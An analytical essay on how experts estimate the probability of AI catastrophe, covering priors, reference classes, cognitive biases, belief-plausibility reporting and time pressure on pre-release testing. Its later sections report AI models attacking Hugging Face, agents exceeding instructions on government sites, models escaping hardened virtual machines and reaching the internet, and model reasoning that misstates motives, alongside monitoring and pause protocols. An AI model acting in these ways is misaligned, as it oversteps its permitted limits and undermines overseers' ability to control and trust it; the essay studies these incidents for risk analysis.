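All these methods assume that the rate stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. The systems of ten years ago could not have taken control of anything important, so the lack of a catastrophe then is weak evidence about today's systems. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with a new security system. The company has no data on failures until someone breaks in, and it will then change the system, so the old estimate will no longer apply. In such cases, the paper concludes, decisions depend mainly on experts' priors.

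Laplace wrote that anyone who understood what governs days and seasons should be far more confident of the next sunrise than his formula implied. Knowledge of how AI systems work should likewise count for more than the number of years without a catastrophe, but experts disagree about whether that knowledge is reassuring.

### Which past cases to count

An analyst who wants a better starting point than the uniform prior can look at a reference class, a set of past cases that seem comparable. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used this method to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that had failed to produce AGI, and Laplace's rule then gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The same method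 can be applied to catastrophic risk.

Davidson rejected that figure because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. He chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. This estimate treats each year of research as a trial. It rises to 8% if trials are defined by growth in researchers' work, and to 15% if they are defined by growth in computing power.

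These estimates are no longer useful as forecasts, since Davidson deliberately ignored everything about AI's progress except that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. But his analysis shows that the first-year chance affected the result more than any other input, and it was also the hardest to estimate. In his framework, 64 years without AGI were not enough on their own to justify an estimate much below 5%. Anyone who went lower must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

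Estimates of catastrophic risk vary much more. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that the estimated chance of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how reference classes were chosen and interpreted. Averages ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. The estimated chance of AGI controlling the resources humans now control was higher, from 5% to 60%.

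Such a range can arise because the estimate depends on which past cases AI is compared with. If AI is one more new technology, the record is reassuring, because no technology has wiped out humanity. An analyst who lists 50 major technologies and applies Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 52 chance of causing extinction, or about 2%. A list of 500 would give 0.2%, so the estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the history of technology. If AI is more like a new and more intelligent species, the record is alarming, since humans have driven many other species to extinction. If warnings about AI belong with past warnings about the end of the world, the record is reassuring because those warnings were all wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

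*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes an earlier study of two groups of forecasters. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. Members of the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had caused the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

AI resembles each of these classes in some ways, and there is no formula for deciding which resemblance matters. An analyst who averages several classes still has to choose the weights. Reference classes are still useful for testing extreme claims. Freitas Groff concludes that most of them don't support a probability of extinction above 50%, but that they do give reason for concern without relying on speculation.

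### How people misjudge thin evidence

Choosing a prior or a reference class takes judgement, and psychologists have found several ways people misjudge limited evidence. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people focus on how striking evidence is and pay too little attention to how much of it there is. They asked people to imagine a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without saying which side, and then gave them the results of some spins. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads, because each result has three more heads than tails. People were overconfident after short, lopsided runs and underconfident after long, mixed ones.

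Reading too much into a small or one-sided sample could push an estimate of AI risk in either direction. A few dramatic transcripts of a model deceiving its testers may raise the estimate too much if the testers also ran thousands of trials without any deception. Ten years without a catastrophe may lower it too much, because ten years is a short record.

Extra information can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In Oskamp's 1965 experiment, people read a patient's life history in four parts. Between the first part and the last, their average confidence in their answers rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%. Similarly, an AI expert could become more confident by reading another hundred papers on a question that none of them can settle. This would tend to push a sceptic's estimate closer to zero and a worried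 expert's closer to certainty, rather than bias estimates in one direction.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1973 that most people think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. More words have R third, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviews evidence that availability also distorts judgements of danger. People in a 1978 study thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated strongly with how much newspapers reported each cause of death (0.85 and 0.89).

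People tend to judge an event as more likely when examples of it come to mind easily, a bias known as the availability heuristic. It could make people underestimate the risk of human extinction from AI, because no one has experienced an extinction, or overestimate it, because almost everyone has seen a film in which machines attack humanity.

Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In a 1982 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had been concerned about social justice as a student. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy. One group estimated the chance that the United States and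 the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher estimates for the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

A detailed story of how AI takes over will therefore tend to raise estimates too far. But Yudkowsky points out that detailed reassurance has the same weakness. If humanity is safe only if five separate safeguards all work, each extra safeguard is one more thing that can fail. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. Since AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, this error would push estimates down.

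People also neglect causes that nobody has listed for them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had branches for causes such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and one for "all other problems", to which one group assigned about 8% of failures. A second group saw the tree with three branches missing. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those branches, so the second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

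Some people may have counted a missing cause under one of the remaining branches, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. An expert who estimates AI risk by listing the ways a catastrophe could happen and adding up their chances will probably get too low a figure, because the list is incomplete. If the expert instead lists the ways things could turn out well and treats the remainder as risk, omissions from that list will make the figure too high.

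### Yudkowsky's claims and later evidence

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was among the first to apply this research to events that could end civilisation. He suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never experienced it. He cites work on flood plains, where residents and managers seemed to treat recent floods as the worst that could happen. But later estimates of AI risk don't all err in one direction. The estimates of the two groups Lohn describes differ by a factor of 250, although neither group has seen an extinction. One of them must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from research on availability.

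He also thinks that when an expert says something is "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise, well-tested model, the real figure is more like 20 to 1, though he adds that this isn't an exact conversion. His evidence includes a 1977 experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. He also cites seven leading engineers who each gave a range for the height at which an embankment would collapse. Each range was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none did. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because all seven were predicting the same embankment.

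Later research suggests that overconfidence on this scale isn't inevitable. Participants in the 1977 experiment had no training or feedback, and in the forecasting tournament run by Moore and colleagues, overconfidence almost disappeared among people who had training and worked in teams. But the tournament's results were averaged over ordinary political questions, so they are little guide to forecasts of one in a million. Yudkowsky's advice to distrust such extreme odds still seems sound, even if the figure of 20 to 1 is a guess.

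Yudkowsky also claims that people who know little about a technology judge its risks by whether they like it. In a 2001 study by Yoav Ganzach, financial analysts recognised that higher returns usually come with higher risk when they rated familiar stocks, but they rated unfamiliar stocks as either high in return and low in risk, or the reverse. Yudkowsky says he made the same mistake with AI. He expected more benefit from it than from any other technology, and at first he felt no anxiety about it. The effect would lower the risk estimates of people who are enthusiastic about AI and raise those of people who dislike it.

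Yudkowsky also gives an example of his own overconfidence. He once put a 90% chance on "Artificial Intelligence being developed between 2005 and 2025", with 2018 as the most likely year, but by 2008 he considered that statement gibberish. Nobody can score the forecast fairly now, because the version he quotes doesn't define artificial intelligence.

Yudkowsky warns readers against looking for biases only in their opponents. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students who knew more about politics were more biased in judging arguments about gun control and affirmative action, because they could think of more objections to views they disliked. Similarly, someone who knows the research on bias can dismiss any estimate of AI risk, high or low, as biased. Yudkowsky recommends checking the factual claims behind an estimate first, because explaining why someone fears AI doesn't show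 whether AI is dangerous.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Experts sometimes reach a tiny probability by careful calculation instead of intuition. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

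P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, then the chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

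The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. So the possibility of a flaw can account for most of the risk, but whether it does has to be judged case by case.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

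An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old at a time when physicists did not know about radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot.

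The paper's main test case is particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because stars have survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated.

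In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this kind of reasoning. People can only live where planets and stars have survived, so they would see a reassuring record even in a universe where such disasters were common. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the error, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. The episode supports the claim that safety arguments contain flaws that experts miss, but correcting such a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

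The same effect weakens human survival as evidence that AI is safe, since survivors will always find that AI has not yet caused human extinction, however dangerous it is. The absence of smaller disasters is better evidence, because people would be alive to record them.

Some physicists have quoted much lower risks for colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Following Ord and colleagues, the paper argues that such a number should give a court little comfort, because the chance of a mistake in deriving it is far greater.

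When a risk estimate is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues give this reply to the objection that doubt could lower an estimate as easily as raise it, which they accept in general. If the estimate is close to 100%, doubt lowers it.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can change both very low and very high estimates of AI risk. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times higher. If a pessimist's argument puts the risk at 95%, with a 20% chance of a flaw and a 20% risk if there is one, the overall risk falls to 80%. The correction matters less for estimates in the middle. Since nobody has a theory of AI catastrophe as well tested as particle physics,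 the chance of a flaw is surely much higher than one in a thousand for sceptics and pessimists alike.

Ord and colleagues' argument applies to every safety case, since any of them could contain a mistake, but a case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments. A later safety report, for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably carry an electric charge, and that, even if both claims were wrong, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. All three arguments would have to fail for the conclusion to be unsafe. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion probability in their example still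 rises to about one in ten million.

### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University policy institute, thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. He asks readers to estimate the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

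One of the die's three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so the other four could have stars, and the plausibility is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 between belief and plausibility is ignorance, which would disappear if someone looked at the hidden sides. These terms come from a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

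Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% could therefore be claiming complete knowledge of the odds, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or almost none, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996].

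Lohn shows that the concerned group, which estimated the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and the sceptics, who estimated it at 0.1%, could have the same belief in catastrophe. Both groups might assign 0.0005 to belief that it will happen. The concerned group might assign 0.0015 to belief that it won't and 0.998 to uncertainty, while the sceptics assign 0.4995 and 0.5. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for these figures, so this is only a possibility. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

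Those questions seem useful and take little effort. Turning the answers back into a probability is harder. Lohn's formula leaves out the third number, which represents ignorance, but an analyst could instead divide it equally between the two outcomes.

| Evidence | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
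| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned group (hypothetical) | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 50% |
| Sceptics (hypothetical) | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25% |

Under the second method, the sceptics' 0.1% becomes 25%. The answer depends on how we treat ignorance, much as the estimate from years without a catastrophe depended on the choice of prior.

Combining experts' judgements is also difficult. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying each of the first expert's figures by each of the second's gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe, 68% for agreement on no catastrophe, and 29% for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. But if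 the experts' 85% and 80% represent ignorance, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

Dempster's rule for combining expert judgements can produce absurd results, as Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example about two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards the diagnoses on which they conflict, which leaves the tumour as a certainty even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by treating the diagnosis as almost entirely unknown, but with three or more experts the result can depend on the order in which the analyst combines their judgements.

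Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so Lohn suggests combining their views with logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that keeps the result close to the individual views. He acknowledges the paradoxes and accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating. His main aim is to help people think and communicate about risk.

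Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more dismissive of the probabilities themselves, arguing in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures give speculation a false air of precision. They also point out that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about an alien invasion. But to rank AI against other dangers, a government has to judge how likely each one is, even if it never writes that judgement down.

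*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts have to extract them from experts' qualitative opinions. When doing nothing is one of the options, analysts have no alternative to using these probabilities.

A rough range may be enough for some decisions. Suppose an analyst treats a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% as lower and upper limits on the chance of catastrophe, though Lohn warns that this is not always valid when experts conflict. A safety measure that is worth taking if the chance is above 1% is then worth taking anywhere in the range. If a more expensive measure is worth taking only above 10%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and someone has to choose a number within it.

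## What time pressure does to risk judgements

Experts asked to quantify a risk usually have a deadline. It can leave them too little time to collect evidence or to think about the evidence they already have. Most experiments on time pressure concern thinking time, because they give all participants the same information and rush only some of them. Both problems can arise when a company tests a new AI model before releasing it.

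### Why hurried decisions are less accurate

Psychologists often explain the effect of time pressure with models in which people accumulate evidence before answering. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews the best known of these. In this model, a person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of noisy evidence, some of it favouring each answer, and responds when the total reaches the threshold for one of them. Instructions to be fast lower the threshold, so people respond on less evidence. Making the task harder instead lowers the quality of the evidence.

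The coin in Griffin and Tversky's experiment lands on one side 60% of the time. Suppose a judge watches it until one side is ahead by k spins, then names that side as the favoured one. The judge's chance of being right is 1/(1 + (2/3)^k).

| Lead required | Chance of being right | Average number of spins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 6 | 92% | 25.2 |

A judge who decides at a lead of three instead of waiting for a lead of six uses about two thirds fewer spins but is 15 percentage points less accurate.

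A low threshold also gives first impressions more influence. Suppose the coin favours tails, but the judge starts with a lean towards heads, as if one head had already come up. If the judge waits for a lead of six, the initial lean raises the chance of wrongly choosing heads from 8% to 12%. If the judge waits for a lead of only two, it raises the chance from 31% to 58%. By the same logic, an expert who has to estimate AI risk in a hurry will depend more on their prior, and experts' priors about AI differ widely.

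The model was built for decisions that take about a second, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Someone who spends a month assessing an AI system also looks for new evidence and reconsiders old evidence, so the model is only an analogy for that kind of work.

### Confidence after a hurried choice

Less accurate judgements can still be well calibrated. A judge who names a side after one spin and reports 60% confidence will be right 60% of the time. The judge becomes overconfident by deciding on less evidence while reporting the same confidence as before. Someone who is used to waiting for a lead of three, and still reports 77% after one spin, is overconfident by 17 points.

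In this simple version of the model, the judge always stops at the same lead and so should be equally confident in right and wrong answers, but real people tend to be more confident when they are right. In 2010 the psychologists Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer proposed that evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, and that people base their confidence on the later total.

Suppose the coin judge names a side after one spin, then sees two more spins before stating a confidence. Over many coins, the average confidence is still 60%, but it is about 63% when the choice is right and 56% when it is wrong. The extra spins come too late to improve the choice, but they give the judge's confidence some discrimination between right and wrong choices.

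Pleskac and Busemeyer tested their theory on six people, who compared the lengths of lines and the populations of cities. When the participants had to choose quickly, they made more mistakes. But they then took longer to rate their confidence, and their ratings distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

A decision deadline therefore needn't worsen a person's confidence judgement, provided they have time to reflect before stating it. An expert who has to write down a probability in the last minutes of a meeting doesn't have that time. In more recent models, people also track how reliable the evidence is, separately from which answer it favours, which is another reason accuracy and confidence may not fall together.

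### How people use information under a deadline

In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied what information people ignore when they are short of time. Participants chose between gambles on a computer that hid each payoff and probability until they moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could see what they looked at and in what order. With 25 seconds per choice, people mostly worked faster and became a little more selective. With 15 seconds, they ignored more information and tended to compare all the gambles on one feature instead of working through each gamble in turn.

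This was a sensible way to adapt, because in the researchers' computer simulations, simple rules did better under severe time limits than a full calculation that ran out of time. But a simple rule works only if the person knows which information matters most. People choosing between gambles can see that a likely payoff matters more than an unlikely one of the same size, whereas AI experts disagree about whether to give more weight to how current systems behave or to arguments about future ones.

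People in a hurry may also focus more on what could go wrong. Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between two gambles. Those with 8 seconds spent more of their time on the possible losses and how likely those losses were, and chose safer gambles. In 2013 Martin Kocher and colleagues found that time pressure made people more cautious when they could only lose money, but not when they could only win it.

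These experiments measured choices, so they don't show that hurried experts will overestimate the risk from AI. A person can give more weight to a loss without thinking it more likely. An expert under time pressure could favour a safety measure more strongly and still give the same probability of catastrophe.

Three experiments that Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund reported in 1983 bear more directly on estimates. Under time pressure, people's opinion of a person depended more on what they had learned first, and the marks they gave an essay depended more on the writer's ethnic group. Their numerical estimates also stayed closer to a starting figure, an effect called anchoring. All three effects were weaker when people expected someone to evaluate their judgement.

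Results in professional settings are mixed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time, and another in which a clock had a similar effect on legal judgements. In a third study, software testers under time pressure were not significantly more inclined to look for confirmation that a program worked.

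Studies have found opposite effects of time pressure on framing. In 2017, Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Adele Diederich found that people who had to choose within about a second were more swayed by whether a gamble was described in terms of gains or losses. In 1993, Ola Svenson and Lehman Benson had found that time pressure made framing effects smaller. It may be that people with very little time react to the wording itself, while people who barely have time to read the problem miss the difference in wording.

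Some well-known findings about time pressure have failed to replicate. In 2012 David Rand and colleagues reported that people who had to decide quickly gave more money to a common fund. When 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments in 2017, they found no overall difference between hurried and unhurried people. A difference appeared only when they excluded everyone who had broken the time limits. But people who answer in time may differ from people who don't, so excluding the slow ones makes the groups no longer comparable. Generosity is very different from risk assessment, but any experiment with a deadline can have this problem.

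### When experienced people can decide quickly

Some experts may perform nearly as well when hurried, though the evidence from chess is mixed. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall compared moves from ordinary games with moves from blitz games, in which players had only seconds per move. The weaker players' moves were clearly worse in blitz, but the masters' moves were nearly as good. The study had only a handful of players, and later work found a larger effect. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to check grandmasters' games and found about a third more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones.

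Trials with doctors have also had mixed results. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) told about 200 junior doctors either to diagnose cases quickly or to be careful and thorough. The quick group was about 20 seconds faster per case, and both groups were right about 45% of the time. In a 2016 trial by Dawood ALQahtani and colleagues, however, doctors did worse when the researchers kept telling them they were behind schedule. Doctors who are working quickly can still slow down for a difficult case, but they may not feel able to if they think they are late.

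Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition help to explain why a chess master can play well quickly. The master has seen how thousands of similar positions turned out and recognises a good move without working it out. An engineer who reads security logs every day may have some of this skill. Nobody has it for AI catastrophe, so an expert's quick answer about it can't draw on experience of past outcomes.

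### Relying on AI advice under a timer

People assessing AI systems increasingly use AI tools, and may rely on them more when in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, most with at least 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pictures, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside the picture. For half of the pictures, participants saw a ten-second timer, and the picture blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still answer after the timer ran out.

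The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A pathologist who first estimated 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60%, and settled on 51% would have a reliance score of 0.55, having moved 11 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate. Average reliance was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. The effect is statistically clear but small, about one percentage point when the AI's estimate is 20 points from the pathologist's own. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.65 without the timer and 3.63 with it.

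Under time pressure, the pathologists changed how they reached their estimates but didn't feel noticeably less sure of them. A confidence rating of 3.6 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of accuracy, so this doesn't show that the timer made them overconfident. Relying more on the AI wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because it was highly accurate on about half of the pictures, and moving towards its estimates on those would have helped.

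The researchers had also predicted that the timer would strengthen confirmation bias, making people readier to accept the AI's mistakes when these resembled their own. Instead, the link between the AI's distance from a person's first estimate and its distance from their final estimate fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with the timer. But much of this fall may reflect people's greater reliance on the AI. If people always moved 55% of the way towards the AI's estimate instead of 49%, the remaining gap would shrink from 51% to 45% of the original, even with no confirmation bias.

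In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found that the order of events played a larger role. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice before thinking about the puzzle, and others only after giving a first answer. In the second experiment, with 316 people, those under time pressure followed wrong advice more often if they saw it before answering. Swaroop and colleagues think that the advice acts as an anchor and that hurried people stop adjusting away from it too early.

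Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved in much the same way after the timer disappeared. If experts do the same, they may not return to careful habits when they have more time later in the day. The paper also cites work by Cao and others in which time pressure sometimes reduced reliance on AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's seems a simple precaution, but it takes time, so a team with a deadline may skip it.

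### Testing before a release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. In its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, published the same month, METR said that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software to help the model carry out tasks, and that more effort would probably have shown higher performance.

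METR's caveat shows that short tests tend to underestimate models. Testers who run out of time may miss something a model can do, but they are much less likely to credit it with something it can't. More computers can help, since testers can then run thousands of short tasks at once, but they help less when a task takes a model days or a person has to read through what the model did.

Some failures may not appear in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that, once staff began to use it, failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI stopped access, built new tests from the failures, and then allowed limited use again. Another month spent studying the original test results would probably not have been enough, because they contained no evidence of the problem.

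Even a long run of clean tests can miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a dangerous failure rule out only rates above about 1%. A rate of 0.1% would still be consistent with that result and would produce about a thousand failures in a million uses.

An assessment can also become firmer with more time. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model had reached that level. The tentativeness of the first judgement did little harm because the company kept testing to settle the question.

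On 28 September OpenAI delayed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is evidence that the company's deadlines aren't always binding. It is weak evidence of how often they are, because companies announce delays but seldom disclose rushed approvals.

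On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation. Such a rule would require developers to delay training until they had the evidence, rather than fit the evidence to the training schedule, though they could still rush the documents.

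Outside evaluators may also get to see more than the last stage before a release. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards in a secure environment at the company. This could reduce the time pressure on them if they can begin early and return to a problem, but it won't help much if they still have to report within a few days.

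### Deciding during an incident

Staff have far less time when a model does something alarming during training. OpenAI set rules for this in August 2026, after a two-week pause that followed a cyberattack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), automated monitors should alert OpenAI's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

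This is a good way to handle time pressure, because staff who are still unsure at the deadline have to take the cautious option and don't need to work out in half an hour how dangerous the activity is. But they may dismiss a real alarm too quickly. If almost every earlier alert was false, staff will expect the next one to be false too, and the coin example suggests that such expectations influence judgement more when the deadline is short. That is an inference from the model, not a finding about OpenAI's teams.

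Staff may also have misleading evidence. Fortune mentions research, including work at the rival laboratory Anthropic, which found that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its motives or goals. Someone with half an hour to decide might read that reasoning, see nothing wrong and look no further.

In another pause, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites over the summer. The company said at the time that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards",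 and that it expected to have to pause again.

In the accumulation model's terms, OpenAI said it would keep its threshold fixed and let the time vary, the reverse of what a deadline does. However, the public can't easily check how much evidence the company needed to become confident, and the pause lasted less than two weeks. Confidence in a safeguard is also an expert judgement and can be as badly calibrated as any other.

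OpenAI did gather new evidence about its safeguards. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company moved this work into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program contained), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. An engineer who judged the containment secure from its design alone would have been wrong.

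OpenAI can now stop the output of a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the August rules still apply, noticing a problem and deciding what to do may take up to an hour before anyone gives that order, which accounts for nearly all of the delay.

### Deadlines for experts and short timelines for AI

No published experiment appears to have varied how long experts have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give experts the same documents, randomly assign them either ten minutes or a week, then compare their estimates and how far an arbitrary starting figure shifted each group's estimates. If they included questions about AI that resolve within a few months, they could also compare the groups' calibration on those questions, though not on catastrophe itself.

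Until someone does this, any claim about hurried estimates of AI risk is an inference from gambles, puzzles, medical images and other tasks. Experts would most likely stay closer to their existing opinion, or to the first number they heard, since both the accumulation model and several kinds of experiment support this. It is much less clear that they would become overconfident, because some might realise how little they had considered and lower their confidence to match. There is no good reason to expect hurried estimates to be generally too high or too low.

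These effects could matter in expert workshops. If a workshop asks for 30 probabilities in an eight-hour day, participants have at most 16 minutes for each. They will probably rely on figures they already had in mind or on whatever the first speaker says. More time may not be enough to make experts agree, however, since months of debate about AI risk have failed to do so.

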